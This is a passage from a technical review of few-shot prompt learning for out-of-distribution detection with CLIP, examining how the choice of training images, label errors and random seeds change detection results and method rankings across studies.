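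### Chance would not produce these two sets

The experiment shows that training on certain ImageNet photographs can make LoCoOp a worse detector. It is much weaker evidence about how much results would differ between two teams that each choose their photographs at random.

Two random draws of training images from ImageNet will be almost equally hard overall, although they can differ a lot within a single class. Suppose we rank the 64 pool images of each class from most to least certain and write each image's position as a number between 0 and 1. If we draw one image per class at random, the expected average position over a thousand classes is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.009. Choosing the least certain image of every class gives an average of 0.99, more than fifty standard deviations higher. With sixteen random images per class, the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.002, while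 the sixteen least certain images average 0.875. Chance matters more in a ten-class task, where the one-shot average has a standard deviation of 0.09.

So the result better fits a case where one team's photographs are consistently harder than the other's, perhaps because that team worked at dusk or took whatever a web search returned. Even then, Yu and colleagues describe no third model trained on randomly chosen images, so it is unclear whether the hard images did damage, the easy ones helped, or both. The two sets probably also differ in variety, because the images a model classifies most confidently tend to be standard views of their class.

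We also can't tell from a low probability what is wrong with a photograph. The heron may be tiny and surrounded by boats, or it may be a chick that looks little like an adult. The label may also be wrong, and picking the least certain images will select mislabelled ones far more often than picking at random. If one in 64 photographs in each class is mislabelled, a random one-shot draw will include a mislabelled photograph for about 16 of the thousand classes. Picking the least certain image could include one for nearly all of them.

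### Bad surrogate features or bad classification?

Yu and colleagues trained only LoCoOp on the two sets. A bad photograph can harm LoCoOp through either of its two losses, and a mislabelled one probably does so through both. If a heron photograph is labelled "tractor", "tractor" will rank low in every region, including those that show the bird, and LoCoOp will treat the whole heron as background. Training plain CoOp on the same sets would have helped to separate the effects of the two losses, because CoOp has no background loss.

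Some evidence supports blaming the surrogate features. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that a fixed rank cut-off ignores how much images differ and so easily lets in wrong background information. Yu and colleagues found that giving uncertain images more weight in the classification loss improved one-shot detection. This would be unexpected if those images did their damage through classification, but the change also altered the balance between the two losses.

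On the other hand, hard images can worsen detection in a model that uses no surrogate features. In *Unleashing Mask*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) studied ordinary image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in ten and a hundred classes. Detection peaked around epoch 60 of 100 and then declined, even while the test loss was still falling. They suspected that the network memorised atypical images in the later epochs, and that this made it more confident on unfamiliar images too.

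To check this, they took the network from epoch 60, computed its cross-entropy loss on each training image, and continued training on either low-loss ("typical") or high-loss ("atypical") images. Ranking by this loss is the same as ranking by the probability of the labelled class, so they selected images by the same criterion as Yu and colleagues. They used small sets of 200 to 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 500 to 1,000 for CIFAR-100. The epoch-60 network classified only 3.5% of the 200 atypical images correctly, compared with 100% of the typical ones.

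Training on atypical images gave a higher FPR95 than training on typical ones in all twelve comparisons, which covered two network designs, two datasets and three set sizes. The gap ranged from 0.5 to 14.5 points and averaged 4.5. For a Wide ResNet trained further on 200 CIFAR-10 images, FPR95 was 66.4% with atypical images and 59.9% with typical ones. The twelve comparisons share networks and probably many images, so they are weaker evidence than twelve independent experiments. Zhu and colleagues also don't report how much these results vary between repeated runs.

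Typical images also produce small gradients if the network already classifies them all correctly, so part of the gap in detection may come from how far each set moved the network from a good starting point. The atypical images did improve classification, so a team that chose training images by accuracy alone could end up with the worse detector.

CoOp may be less exposed to this problem because it trains only the shared context, whereas a full network has enough parameters to memorise individual photographs. The CIFAR results make it plausible that some of the harm to LoCoOp came through classification, but they do not show how much.

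### Wrong labels

Label errors are easier to study than "hard" images because an experimenter can add them at a known rate without changing the photographs. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested how label errors affect OOD detection in ordinary image classifiers. They trained three network designs on 22 sets of labels, some clean, some with real human errors and some with artificial ones. With three seeds and two saved versions of each network, this produced 396 classifiers, to which they applied twenty OOD detectors.

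Even 9% wrong labels on CIFAR-10 lowered the median AUROC by more than 5%. Three people had labelled each image and the majority label was used, so the remaining errors are about as mild as crowd-sourced errors get.

The kind of label error also affected detection. At the same error rate, human mistakes and uniformly random ones led to similar accuracy, but most detectors did worse with the random ones. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels wrong, the best AUROC for a detector that uses the highest softmax probability was 70.9% with human errors and 66.9% with random ones, compared with 79.9% with clean labels. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that human errors concentrate on certain classes and kinds of image, so a network can learn to be less confident on those, while random errors make it less confident on all images.

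They also found that the highest softmax probability is about as good as random guessing at telling misclassified ID images from OOD ones. Anything that makes the classifier err more often therefore adds low-scoring ID images, which lower the threshold. MCM also scores images by their highest softmax value, so it probably shares this weakness, but none of the 396 classifiers used CLIP.

*COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) used a setup closer to prompt learning. It froze CLIP's image encoder and trained a linear classifier on the encoder's image vectors, once with clean CIFAR-100 labels and once with human labels, about 40% of which were wrong. For comparison, it also fine-tuned a whole ResNet-18 on the same labels. The near OOD data was CIFAR-10, which contains similar-looking photographs of other classes, and the far OOD data was SVHN, which contains images of house numbers.

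| Model | Accuracy, clean / wrong labels | AUROC, CIFAR-10 (near) | AUROC, SVHN (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, all layers trained | 83.3 / 62.2 | 83.2 / 71.6 | 81.3 / 81.4 |
| Linear classifier on frozen CLIP | 80.0 / 71.2 | 79.9 / 74.6 | 93.3 / 92.8 |
| CLIP without training | 66.5 | 74.0 | 82.2 |

*All figures in per cent. The first number in each pair is for clean labels, the second for labels with about 40% errors.*

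Freezing the image encoder roughly halved the damage that wrong labels caused on near OOD images, from 11.6 points to 5.4. But it left the trained classifier only half a point better than CLIP with no further training. On images of house numbers, wrong labels made almost no difference to either trained model.

If prompt learning behaves similarly, the standard ImageNet test could miss much of the effect of bad labels, because its OOD datasets are semantically far from ImageNet. This is a guess based on one pair of datasets. The linear classifier also had 50,000 training images, about 500 per class, so labelling errors could average out. A sixteen-shot prompt is trained on far fewer images per class, but it also has about a sixth as many trainable parameters.

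The experiments with wrong labels in prompt learning itself concern classification. *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?* (2023) uses CoOp with sixteen shared context vectors and sixteen training images per class. It replaces 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the labels with random other classes, so the lowest rate mislabels an average of two images per class. *CRoF* (2024), by contrast, describes CLIP as prone to misclassification when few-shot labels are wrong. It proposes more distinctive class descriptions and softer labels that take CLIP's own predictions into account. Neither paper shows how wrong labels affect FPR95, and the CIFAR results are a reason not to infer it from accuracy.

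The gradient from the previous section suggests why one wrong label might matter a lot. The clear heron photograph produces a very small gradient on the text vectors when it is labelled correctly, but the gradient would be about 19,000 times larger if the label were "tractor". In a small training set, a few clear but mislabelled photographs could dominate the early training steps.

The shared context limits the effect of these strong pulls. Random errors pull the text vectors in unrelated directions, so many of the pulls should cancel. Consistent errors, such as labelling most cranes as herons, would add up. Random label flips may therefore harm CoOp less than consistent errors do, although they were harder for most detectors on ordinary classifiers. None of these experiments tests that prediction.

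### Training images that belong to no class

A few-shot training set can also contain photographs of things outside the class list, such as an egret in a folder of herons when the task has no egret class. In *Reliable Few-shot Learning under Dual Noises*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) propose DETA++, a method for handling both this problem and cluttered backgrounds. They evaluated it on few-shot classification and OOD detection, but added noise to the training images only for classification, so they did not test how noisy training images affect detection.

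DETA++ compares every region of a training photograph with regions of the other photographs. If φ is a region's average similarity to regions from other images of its own class, and ψ its average similarity to regions from other classes, then within a class the region's weight is proportional to

$$e^{\varphi - \psi}$$

A region of heron plumage gets a high weight because it should resemble regions in other heron photographs and little else, while a patch of sky gets a low weight because it could come from any class. A photograph's weight is the average of its regions' weights, so the egret should count for less than the herons. One loss pulls the high-weight regions towards their class, and another lowers the model's confidence on regions whose weight falls below a threshold, much as LoCoOp does with its background regions.

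This also depends on which images are drawn. With one shot, φ has no other images of the class to average. If all sixteen training images of herons show them standing in water, the water will look typical of herons and may receive a high weight.

Zhang and colleagues ran the classification test on Meta-Dataset, which combines ten image collections, with ten training images per class. They added photographs from unseen classes at ratios of 10% to 70% and measured accuracy for six pretrained models. One was a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, and they fine-tuned all its weights.

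| Ratio of unseen-class images | CLIP, fine-tuned | With DETA++ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.3 | 79.0 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 70.1 | 74.2 | 4.1 |
| 30% | 64.9 | 69.6 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 54.0 | 58.4 | 4.4 |
| 70% | 35.7 | 41.0 | 5.3 |

*Classification accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten image collections.*

Most of DETA++'s gain over the ordinary model is present without any added noise. At a noise ratio of 30%, the ordinary model loses 10.4 points of accuracy and the DETA++ model loses 9.4, so the method improves accuracy somewhat at every noise level but only slightly reduces the sensitivity to bad images. Zhang and colleagues also raised the share of photographs with cluttered backgrounds in small five-class tasks, and accuracy fell there as well.

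The OOD detection experiments applied DETA++ to CoOp with sixteen ordinary ImageNet photographs per class, and the paper describes no added noise. The noise of concern here was in the test images, where the detector has to reject unfamiliar objects and ignore clutter. The experiments scored images with MCM and added a fifth OOD collection, NINCO, whose makers removed overlaps with ImageNet's classes. Average FPR95 fell from 39.5% with CoOp to 30.9% with DETA++, and average AUROC rose from 90.9% to 92.9%. LoCoOp, also scored with MCM, had an FPR95 of 37.2% and an AUROC of 91.5%.

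This is a large improvement, but it was measured with ordinary training sets, so it doesn't show how well either method would work with bad ones. When Zhang and colleagues added the components one at a time, the loss on low-weight regions reduced FPR95 the most, by 4.2 points. FPR95 fell by 14 to 15 points on the OOD collections iNaturalist, SUN and Places, but by only 1.8 points on NINCO, and it rose by 2.3 points on Textures. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the Textures images have almost no background for the method to use.

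## How far results move when training is repeated

Yu and colleagues compared easy and hard training sets that were far more extreme than chance would produce. Repeating an ordinary experiment with new random seeds gives a measure of how much results vary by chance. A new seed usually changes other random choices as well as the training images, so the true spread across seeds is roughly an upper limit on the variation caused by the choice of images.

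Yu and colleagues report such spreads for several existing methods on the standard ImageNet test. CoOp's FPR95 on iNaturalist was 43.80% with a spread of 4.33 points at one shot, and 28.25% with a spread of 4.68 points at sixteen shots. If the results follow a normal distribution, two runs differ on average by 1.13 times the spread. Two teams that each train CoOp once on sixteen images per class would therefore get results about 5.3 points apart on average. The iNaturalist test set has 10,000 images, so one team's detector would wrongly accept about 530 more images than the other's.

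LoCoOp looks much steadier. Its average FPR95 across the four OOD datasets was 34.94% at one shot, with a spread of 0.65 points, and 29.47% at sixteen shots, with a spread of 0.29. By the same calculation, the results of two teams training with sixteen shots would differ by only a third of a point.

AUROC, which does not depend on a single threshold, moves less than FPR95. For one-shot CoOp on iNaturalist, its spread was 0.70 points.

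### Does the spread shrink with more shots?

If the draw of training images were the only source of variation, the $1/\sqrt{k}$ rule would make the sixteen-shot spread about a quarter of the one-shot spread. Two sets of experiments allow this comparison. Yu and colleagues tested CoOp, LoCoOp, ID-like, NegPrompt and LSN; the last two also learn "negative" prompts for what each class is not. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* reran CoOp and LoCoOp and added Local-Prompt, which learns prompts for image regions and has about 9.8 million trainable parameters, compared with CoOp's 8,192.

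| Method | 1 shot | 16 shots | Predicted spread at 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 42.38 ± 1.92 | 35.09 ± 1.60 | 0.48 |
| LoCoOp | 34.94 ± 0.65 | 29.47 ± 0.29 | 0.16 |
| ID-like | 34.72 ± 0.80 | 32.12 ± 1.09 | 0.20 |
| NegPrompt | 62.08 ± 3.71 | 37.34 ± 1.41 | 0.93 |
| LSN | 51.47 ± 1.53 | 39.58 ± 0.73 | 0.38 |
| CoOp, MCM (rerun) | 44.86 ± 1.19 | 37.50 ± 0.90 | 0.30 |
| CoOp, GL-MCM (rerun) | 37.12 ± 2.75 | 31.91 ± 1.06 | 0.69 |
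| LoCoOp (rerun) | 32.27 ± 2.50 | 29.01 ± 1.48 | 0.63 |
| Local-Prompt (rerun) | 34.05 ± 2.75 | 24.88 ± 0.24 | 0.69 |

*Average FPR95 in per cent over four OOD collections, with the spread over repeated runs. The first five rows are from Yu and colleagues, the last four from* Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection. *The last column is a quarter of the one-shot spread.*

The spread fell in eight of the nine rows, but only Local-Prompt's fell by a factor of four or more. The median reduction was a factor of 2.1, close to that in the earlier example, where the draw contributed 2 points at one shot and everything else contributed 1 point. Other combinations would give the same figure, and the measurements are too rough to distinguish them.

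Yu and colleagues say only that they ran "multiple trials", and the reruns used "several repeats". If that means three runs, as is usual in this field, each reported standard deviation is very uncertain. For normally distributed results, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs is about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. CoOp's one-shot standard deviation of 4.33 points on iNaturalist could therefore reflect a true value between 2.3 and 27 points, and LoCoOp's 0.29 could reflect a true value as large as 1.8 points.

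Comparing two such estimates is even harder, because they could easily differ by a factor of up to six even if the true spread were the same at one and sixteen shots. For CoOp on iNaturalist, the estimated spread did not fall at all, but the true spread could still have fallen fourfold. If the nine rows were independent, the typical reduction would be a factor of about 1.1 to 3.8. CoOp accounts for three of the rows, so they are not independent and the actual uncertainty is larger. The spread probably falls with more shots, but probably by less than $1/\sqrt{k}$ predicts.

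Only Local-Prompt's spread fell faster than predicted. It was 2.75 points at one shot, 2.48 at two, 0.53 at four and 0.24 at sixteen, an elevenfold reduction. Chance is unlikely to produce a reduction that large if the true spread stayed constant, but it could easily have exaggerated a fourfold reduction.

CoOp's reruns on iNaturalist show how erratic these estimates can be. Under MCM, the spread was 2.3 points at one shot, 4.4 at two, 8.7 at four and 2.6 at sixteen. Under GL-MCM, which also scores image regions, it was 6.6, 3.4, 1.7 and 1.0 at the same shot counts. The MCM results alone would suggest that more shots do not reduce the spread, while the GL-MCM results alone would suggest that they reduce it even more than predicted.

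### Spreads with fewer classes

The draw of training images should matter more when fewer classes share the context. With the same number of shots per class, the error in the context should be about 3.2 times as large with 100 classes as with 1,000. In the reruns, LoCoOp's spread was smaller with 100 ImageNet classes (0.90 points) than with 1,000 (1.56), while Local-Prompt's was larger (1.22 compared with 0.53). Average FPR95 was much lower with 100 classes, about 16% for both methods, which leaves less room for the results to vary. These two comparisons are therefore weak evidence for or against the prediction.

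A harder test used ten ImageNet classes as ID and twenty others as OOD, again with four shots, for a total of forty training images. LoCoOp's FPR95 averaged 15.67% with a spread of 3.02 points, and Local-Prompt's averaged 14.77% with a spread of 3.43. Mambo, the method proposed alongside these reruns, had the best average at 13.43%, but its spread was 9.78 points. The averages differ by at most 2.24 points, which is less than the spread of any of the three methods.

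These larger spreads could mean that the draw of training images matters more when the class list is short, but they could also come from the test itself. The test uses only one OOD collection, so variation can't average out across collections. If it uses ImageNet's fifty validation images per class, it has only 500 ID images, and the 25 lowest-scoring ones determine the threshold. A tuned prompt could then move FPR95 noticeably by changing the scores of a few difficult images.

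### A steady average can hide unsteady results

ID-like, which makes its outliers from random crops of the training images, had a one-shot average FPR95 of 34.72% with a spread of only 0.80 points. The results for the four OOD collections were much less steady:

| OOD collection | FPR95 | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 12.07 | 0.88 |
| SUN | 40.55 | 5.84 |
| Places | 47.94 | 5.24 |
| Textures | 38.34 | 13.39 |
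| Average | 34.72 | 0.80 |

*One-shot ID-like in the experiments of Yu and colleagues, in per cent and percentage points.*

On Textures, a run one standard deviation better than average would accept 25% of the OOD images, and a run one standard deviation worse would accept 52%. If the errors on the four collections were independent, the spread of their average would be

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{0.88^2 + 5.84^2 + 5.24^2 + 13.39^2} \approx 3.9$$

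The reported spread is about a fifth of that, so the errors must have offset one another. The five spreads are consistent only if the result on Textures and the sum of the other three results had a correlation of −0.97 or stronger. The runs that did well on Textures did badly on the other three, mainly on the two scene collections.

One possible explanation is that ID-like's OOD prompts come to describe whatever the outlier crops show. If many of those crops show plain surfaces, the prompts may detect textures but miss landscapes, and the opposite may happen if the crops show more scenery. But with three runs, unrelated errors would produce a correlation this strong about one time in fourteen. The pattern mostly disappears at sixteen shots, where the spread on Textures is 5.12 points. The reported spread of the average is 1.09, close to the 1.3 expected if the errors were independent.

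Errors on different OOD collections can also move together. When *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* reran LoCoOp at one shot, the spreads on the four collections were 4.10, 0.87, 1.70 and 4.20 points. Their average would have a spread of 1.5 points if the errors were independent and 2.7 if they always moved together. The reported spread of the average was 2.50. The shared threshold might explain this, because a run that gives low scores to its most difficult ID images needs a lower threshold, which lets in more images from every OOD collection.

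If a team knows what kind of unfamiliar image to expect, the spread on the most similar collection is more informative than the spread of the average across all four. For example, Textures may be the most relevant test for an inspection system that has to reject unknown materials.

### How shots and scores move the average

In the original experiments in *LoCoOp*, one-shot CoOp had an average FPR95 of 44.81% under MCM, worse than the 42.82% without training.

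It is unclear whether that two-point loss is real. The reruns gave almost the same figure for one-shot CoOp with MCM, 44.86%, but Yu and colleagues measured 42.38% for one-shot CoOp and 42.61% for zero-shot MCM, practically a tie. The loss on iNaturalist is more consistent. In all three sets of experiments, one-shot CoOp had an FPR95 between 43% and 44% there, about twelve points worse than the untuned model. A one-shot run one standard deviation better than average would still have an FPR95 of about 39.5%, so a lucky draw would usually not be enough to match the untuned model. In the average, a better result on Textures offsets much of the iNaturalist loss.

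Under GL-MCM, the results also depend on who ran the experiment:

| Shots | CoOp, original | LoCoOp, original | LoCoOp, Yu and colleagues | LoCoOp, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6 | 33.5 | 34.9 ± 0.7 | 32.3 ± 2.5 |
| 2 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 30.3 | 32.0 ± 0.7 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 29.6 | 29.4 | 29.4 ± 1.6 |
| 8 | 31.8 | 28.2 | – | – |
| 16 | 30.7 | 28.7 | 29.5 ± 0.3 | 29.0 ± 1.5 |

*Average FPR95 in per cent. "Original" means the experiments in* LoCoOp, *where zero-shot GL-MCM had an FPR95 of 35.5%; "rerun" means those in* Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection. *A dash means that the experiment did not include that number of shots.*

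CoOp did worse than the untuned model at both one and two shots. LoCoOp improved by 3 to 5.5 points between one and four shots, but its results changed by less than a point between four and sixteen shots in all three columns. If a team already has four images per class, labelling twelve more might improve its result by no more than repeating the training could raise or lower it. Under MCM, however, LoCoOp improved by three points between four and sixteen shots, so the plateau may be specific to GL-MCM.

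The choice of score changes CoOp's averages by more than any of their spreads. In the original experiments, changing from MCM to GL-MCM lowered its average FPR95 by 8.2 points at one shot and 6.2 at sixteen. This makes CoOp's results hard to compare across papers. Yu and colleagues use GL-MCM for their own method but don't state which score they used for CoOp. Their CoOp results resemble the original MCM results and are four to six points worse than the original GL-MCM results, a difference that probably comes from the score.

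Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, also tested different numbers of shots and different detection scores on smaller tasks. They drew training images at random, sixteen per class by default, and initialized CoOp's four context vectors with the words "a photo of a". They compared MCM with two other scores, the highest raw similarity and the highest softmax probability at CLIP's usual low temperature.

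On Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects, CoOp lowered average FPR95 from 37.96% to 8.35% under the raw similarity, and from 15.28% to 6.41% under MCM. Results under both scores improved with more shots, and MCM already worked well with few. The low-temperature score did much worse. With a ViT-B/32 image encoder, which uses larger image patches than ViT-B/16, CoOp's average FPR95 was 26.40% under that score and 6.17% under MCM.

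The raw similarity sometimes outperformed MCM. With a ResNet-50 encoder on Caltech-101, the raw similarity gave 12.65% and MCM gave 14.67% (lower is better). The raw similarity was also better for CoOp on Food-101, at 0.36% compared with 2.71%. On ImageNet, MCM was better by 7.44 points.

Ming and Li report averages without spreads, so their experiments do not show whether one score varies less than another across draws of the training images. CoOp's average FPR95 under MCM was 0.05% on Stanford-Cars, whose classes are car models. Nearly every draw would look equally good on a test this easy, so a small spread there would be little evidence of how the detector performs on harder images. Prompt learning changed the angles between image and text vectors by only a few degrees, while FPR95 on Caltech-101 fell by tens of points. Two draws could therefore produce quite different detectors even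 if their text vectors are close together.

### What changed between one run and the next

Neither Yu and colleagues nor *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* specifies what varied between repeated runs. If the seed controlled every random choice in both sets of experiments, as it does in CoOp's shared code, the reported spreads mix the effects of the images, the starting vectors and the batch order. Yu and colleagues have released their code, so readers can check which random choices the seed controls before attributing a spread to the choice of images.

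Two studies of other tasks separate some of these effects. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tuned one to three prompt vectors for object detection with a frozen vision-language model. The benchmark supplies a fixed set of ten-shot training images for each task, and every prompt starts from the embedding of a single space character, so a new seed should change neither the images nor the starting vectors. Results still varied by 20% to 28% between seeds, based on two extra runs per dataset. The paper therefore treats differences of less than about one point in detection score as ties. Its method averages 14.2 points on the benchmark.

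If CoOp is similarly sensitive to batch order, much of the variation in its results is unrelated to which photographs the team labelled. The comparison is rough, because the detection experiments used batches of four images and a model that writes its answers as text, while CoOp uses batches of 32 and compares vectors.

Zhaksylyk, Christmann and Fritz (2026), in *Steering to the Point*, tested segmentation, where a model has to outline a named object, with a simulated expert who clicks once somewhere inside the object. Across three random clicks, the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, measured from 0 to 1, had a spread of 0.012 to 0.079 depending on the dataset. The spread was largest on aerial photographs, where the overlap averaged 0.568. The model did no training between clicks, so this variation comes entirely from where the click landed.

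The detection study measures how much results vary when training is repeated on the same examples, and the segmentation experiment measures how much an output varies with the annotation, without any training. Neither experiment changes only the labelled training images, so neither isolates the effect of which images are chosen.

### Differences between papers

Results for the same method can also differ between papers by more than the reported spreads. LoCoOp's sixteen-shot average was 28.66% in the original experiments and 29.47% in those of Yu and colleagues. This 0.81-point gap is almost three times Yu and colleagues' reported spread of 0.29 points. That spread may be an underestimate, as the rerun's 1.48-point spread suggests, but the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, Yu and colleagues trained for 25 passes through the data, while the original experiments used 50.

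Some of the gap may be unrelated to training. Zero-shot GL-MCM involves no training and no random draw, yet its average FPR95 is 35.47% in *LoCoOp* and 35.06% in the experiments of Yu and colleagues, about 0.4 points apart. Differences in image processing or prompt wording could account for this.

Published results differ far more on the smaller tests. With twenty ImageNet classes as ID and ten others as OOD, Yu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 34.40% for LoCoOp. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports 5.73% for the same method at four shots, with a spread of 2.19 points. The choice of training images alone cannot plausibly explain a gap of almost 29 points. The two sets of experiments must have differed in the number of shots, the test images, the score or some other setting. Comparing LoCoOp's result from one paper with another method's result from the other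 is therefore unreliable.

### Does the best method stay the best?

A new draw matters most to someone choosing between methods if it changes which one wins. Suppose one team trains LoCoOp once and another trains Local-Prompt once, each on its own random images. Taking the averages and spreads from the reruns at face value and assuming normal distributions, one can estimate how often the method with the worse average would come out ahead:

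| Shots | LoCoOp | Local-Prompt | Better on average | Chance that the other wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.27 ± 2.50 | 34.05 ± 2.75 | LoCoOp | 32% |
| 4 | 29.41 ± 1.56 | 27.45 ± 0.53 | Local-Prompt | 12% |
| 16 | 29.01 ± 1.48 | 24.88 ± 0.24 | Local-Prompt | under 1% |

*Average FPR95 in per cent, from* Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection. *The last column is a calculation from those figures.*

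These chances are as uncertain as the spreads used to calculate them, but the trend makes sense. At one shot, the two methods score close together and both vary a lot, so a single run is weak evidence of which is better. At sixteen shots, the gap is wide and the ranking is fairly reliable. In the one-shot results of Yu and colleagues, ID-like leads LoCoOp by only 0.2 points, so their order is almost random.

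Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, estimated such chances directly for ordinary image classifiers. They tested five detection methods, running 1,000 trials of each method on each dataset. In each trial, they split the dataset's classes at random into ID and OOD and trained a ResNet-18 on the ID classes. To imitate a typical published experiment, they then picked five results per method at random and noted which method had the best average. They repeated this 10,000 times.

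Three of the five methods each had a substantial chance of ranking first. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, every method, including the simplest, ranked first more than 15% of the time under one of the measures. Kirchheim and colleagues also counted how many runs a standard significance test needed to tell two methods apart. Five or fewer runs were enough for only six pairs, and for some pairs 1,000 runs were not enough.

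These experiments overstate the problem for the ImageNet test, where the ID classes are the same in every run. To check how much of the variation came from the choice of classes, Kirchheim and colleagues fixed five class splits of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and trained with 100 seeds on each. AUROC still varied considerably within every split.

Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, separated the causes further. Using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they ran separate experiments that varied the training seed, the split between training and test images, and the random choice of OOD test images. Changing the split is most like drawing a new few-shot training set, although it also changes the ID test images.

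| Classifier and OOD images | New seeds | New training and test images | New OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 as OOD | 0.5 | 22.7 | 0.4 |
| MobileNet on CIFAR-100, SVHN as OOD | 5.0 | 21.3 | 0.3 |
| ResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 as OOD | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| ResNet on CIFAR-10, SVHN as OOD | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

*Spread of FPR95 in percentage points for a detector that uses the highest softmax probability, from Szyc and colleagues.*

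For MobileNet, changing the training images had a far larger effect than changing the seed, while for ResNet the two effects were about equal. MobileNet's accuracy varied by only half a point between divisions, so the effect was not visible from accuracy. With CIFAR-10 as OOD, MobileNet's average FPR95 was 82% across seeds and 67% across divisions. This gap suggests that a few divisions behaved very differently from the rest, so the figure of 22.7 may not describe a typical pair of draws.

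The ranking of the seven detectors in the study changed with both the seed and the division, but hardly at all with the choice of OOD test images. Even for the same trained networks, a ranking can be stable on one OOD collection and close to random on another. With SVHN as OOD, a nearest-neighbour detector on the ResNet ranked anywhere from second to seventh, depending on the seed. With CIFAR-100 as OOD, the same three detectors took the top three places every time.

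Rankings of CLIP-based detectors also change when the benchmark changes. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection…*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) built ImageNet-X by splitting ImageNet into 500 ID and 500 OOD classes, with closely related classes on opposite sides, such as Dalmatians (ID) and Great Pyrenees (OOD). They also built tests from real-world collections, including iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera photographs.

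| Method and score | Usual far OOD test | ImageNet-X | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, MCM | 90.52 | 74.32 | 76.42 |
| Zero-shot, GL-MCM | 92.08 | 75.36 | 72.46 |
| CoOp, MCM | 92.38 | 76.63 | 71.35 |
| LoCoOp, GL-MCM | 93.49 | 73.74 | 65.50 |
| NegPrompt | 92.73 | 80.95 | 57.62 |

*AUROC in per cent, from Noda and colleagues. The tuned methods used sixteen shots, and their results are averages over three seeds.*

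LoCoOp has the highest AUROC of these five on the usual kind of test and the lowest on ImageNet-X. NegPrompt leads on ImageNet-X and comes last on the wildlife photographs. Noda and colleagues report no spreads, so chance could account for some of the smaller gaps, such as the 0.6 points between LoCoOp and zero-shot MCM on ImageNet-X. Chance is less likely to explain LoCoOp's drop from first to last, because the AUROC spreads for its sixteen-shot average on the standard test are well under a point. But spreads could be larger on ImageNet-X because its OOD images are much harder to tell from the ID ones.

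The choice of score also complicates this comparison, because Noda and colleagues tested CoOp with MCM and LoCoOp with GL-MCM. On iWildCam, switching from MCM to GL-MCM lowers the untuned model's result by four points, which could explain part of the six-point gap between LoCoOp and the higher-scoring CoOp. On ImageNet-X, GL-MCM slightly raises the untuned model's result, so the score is a less likely reason for LoCoOp's low result there.

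Sixteen-shot training also raised classification accuracy on iWildCam from 7.6% to 40.8% with CoOp and to 45.4% with LoCoOp, but AUROC fell by 5 and 11 points, respectively, compared with zero-shot MCM. A team that judged its sixteen photographs per species by classification accuracy would have missed that training made the model worse at detecting unknown animals.

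## Experiments on choosing which images to label

Most experiments on choosing training images measure classification accuracy, not out-of-distribution detection. Two studies report detection results for chosen images, but both train whole networks instead of tuning a prompt.

*Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) comes closest. Its ID classes are the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and people label images from a mixed pool. Half the pool is corrupted photographs of these classes, and a tenth is texture images that belong to none of them. The experiments compared several rules for picking the 1,000 images to label. The entropy rule picks images for which the model spreads its probability most evenly over the classes, and the margin rule picks those with the smallest gap in probability between the two most probable classes.

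| Rule | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy on ID images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.45 | 95.41 | 94.84 |
| Entropy | 8.19 | 96.66 | 94.80 |
| Margin | 6.37 | 97.68 | 94.56 |

*All figures in per cent, from* Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback.

Models trained on images chosen by either uncertainty rule detected out-of-distribution inputs better than those trained on randomly chosen images. The three rules rank in the opposite order on accuracy, but their accuracies differ by only 0.28 points. The differences in FPR95 are also modest. In experiments by Szyc and colleagues, changing only the training seed produced a spread of about two points among CIFAR-10 classifiers.

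The result probably does not apply to CoOp. In this experiment, the annotators also identify the texture images as OOD, so the detector can learn from real OOD examples. A random sample of 1,000 images should contain about a hundred textures, and selecting by uncertainty would probably yield more. A team that tunes a prompt labels only images of its own classes, so its detector has no real OOD examples to learn from.

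*Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty* (2023) instead uses the model's uncertainty to choose which images to remove from the full ImageNet training set. Removing 30% slightly improved detection on ImageNet-O, a set of images from other classes that ImageNet classifiers tend to label confidently. The area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better, rose from 21.98% to 22.61%. The pruned set still has about 900 images per class, so the result is weak evidence about choosing sixteen per class.

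### Four rules for ranking candidates

The main study of image choice for prompt learning, *What Makes Good Few-shot Examples for Vision-Language Models?* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), measures only accuracy. It first shows how much CoOp's results can vary. Trained on two images per class from FGVCAircraft, which has a hundred classes of aircraft, CoOp reached accuracies of 27.60%, 3.60% and 26.90% with three different seeds. On a second dataset, the accuracies were 66.7%, 56.9% and 59.9%.

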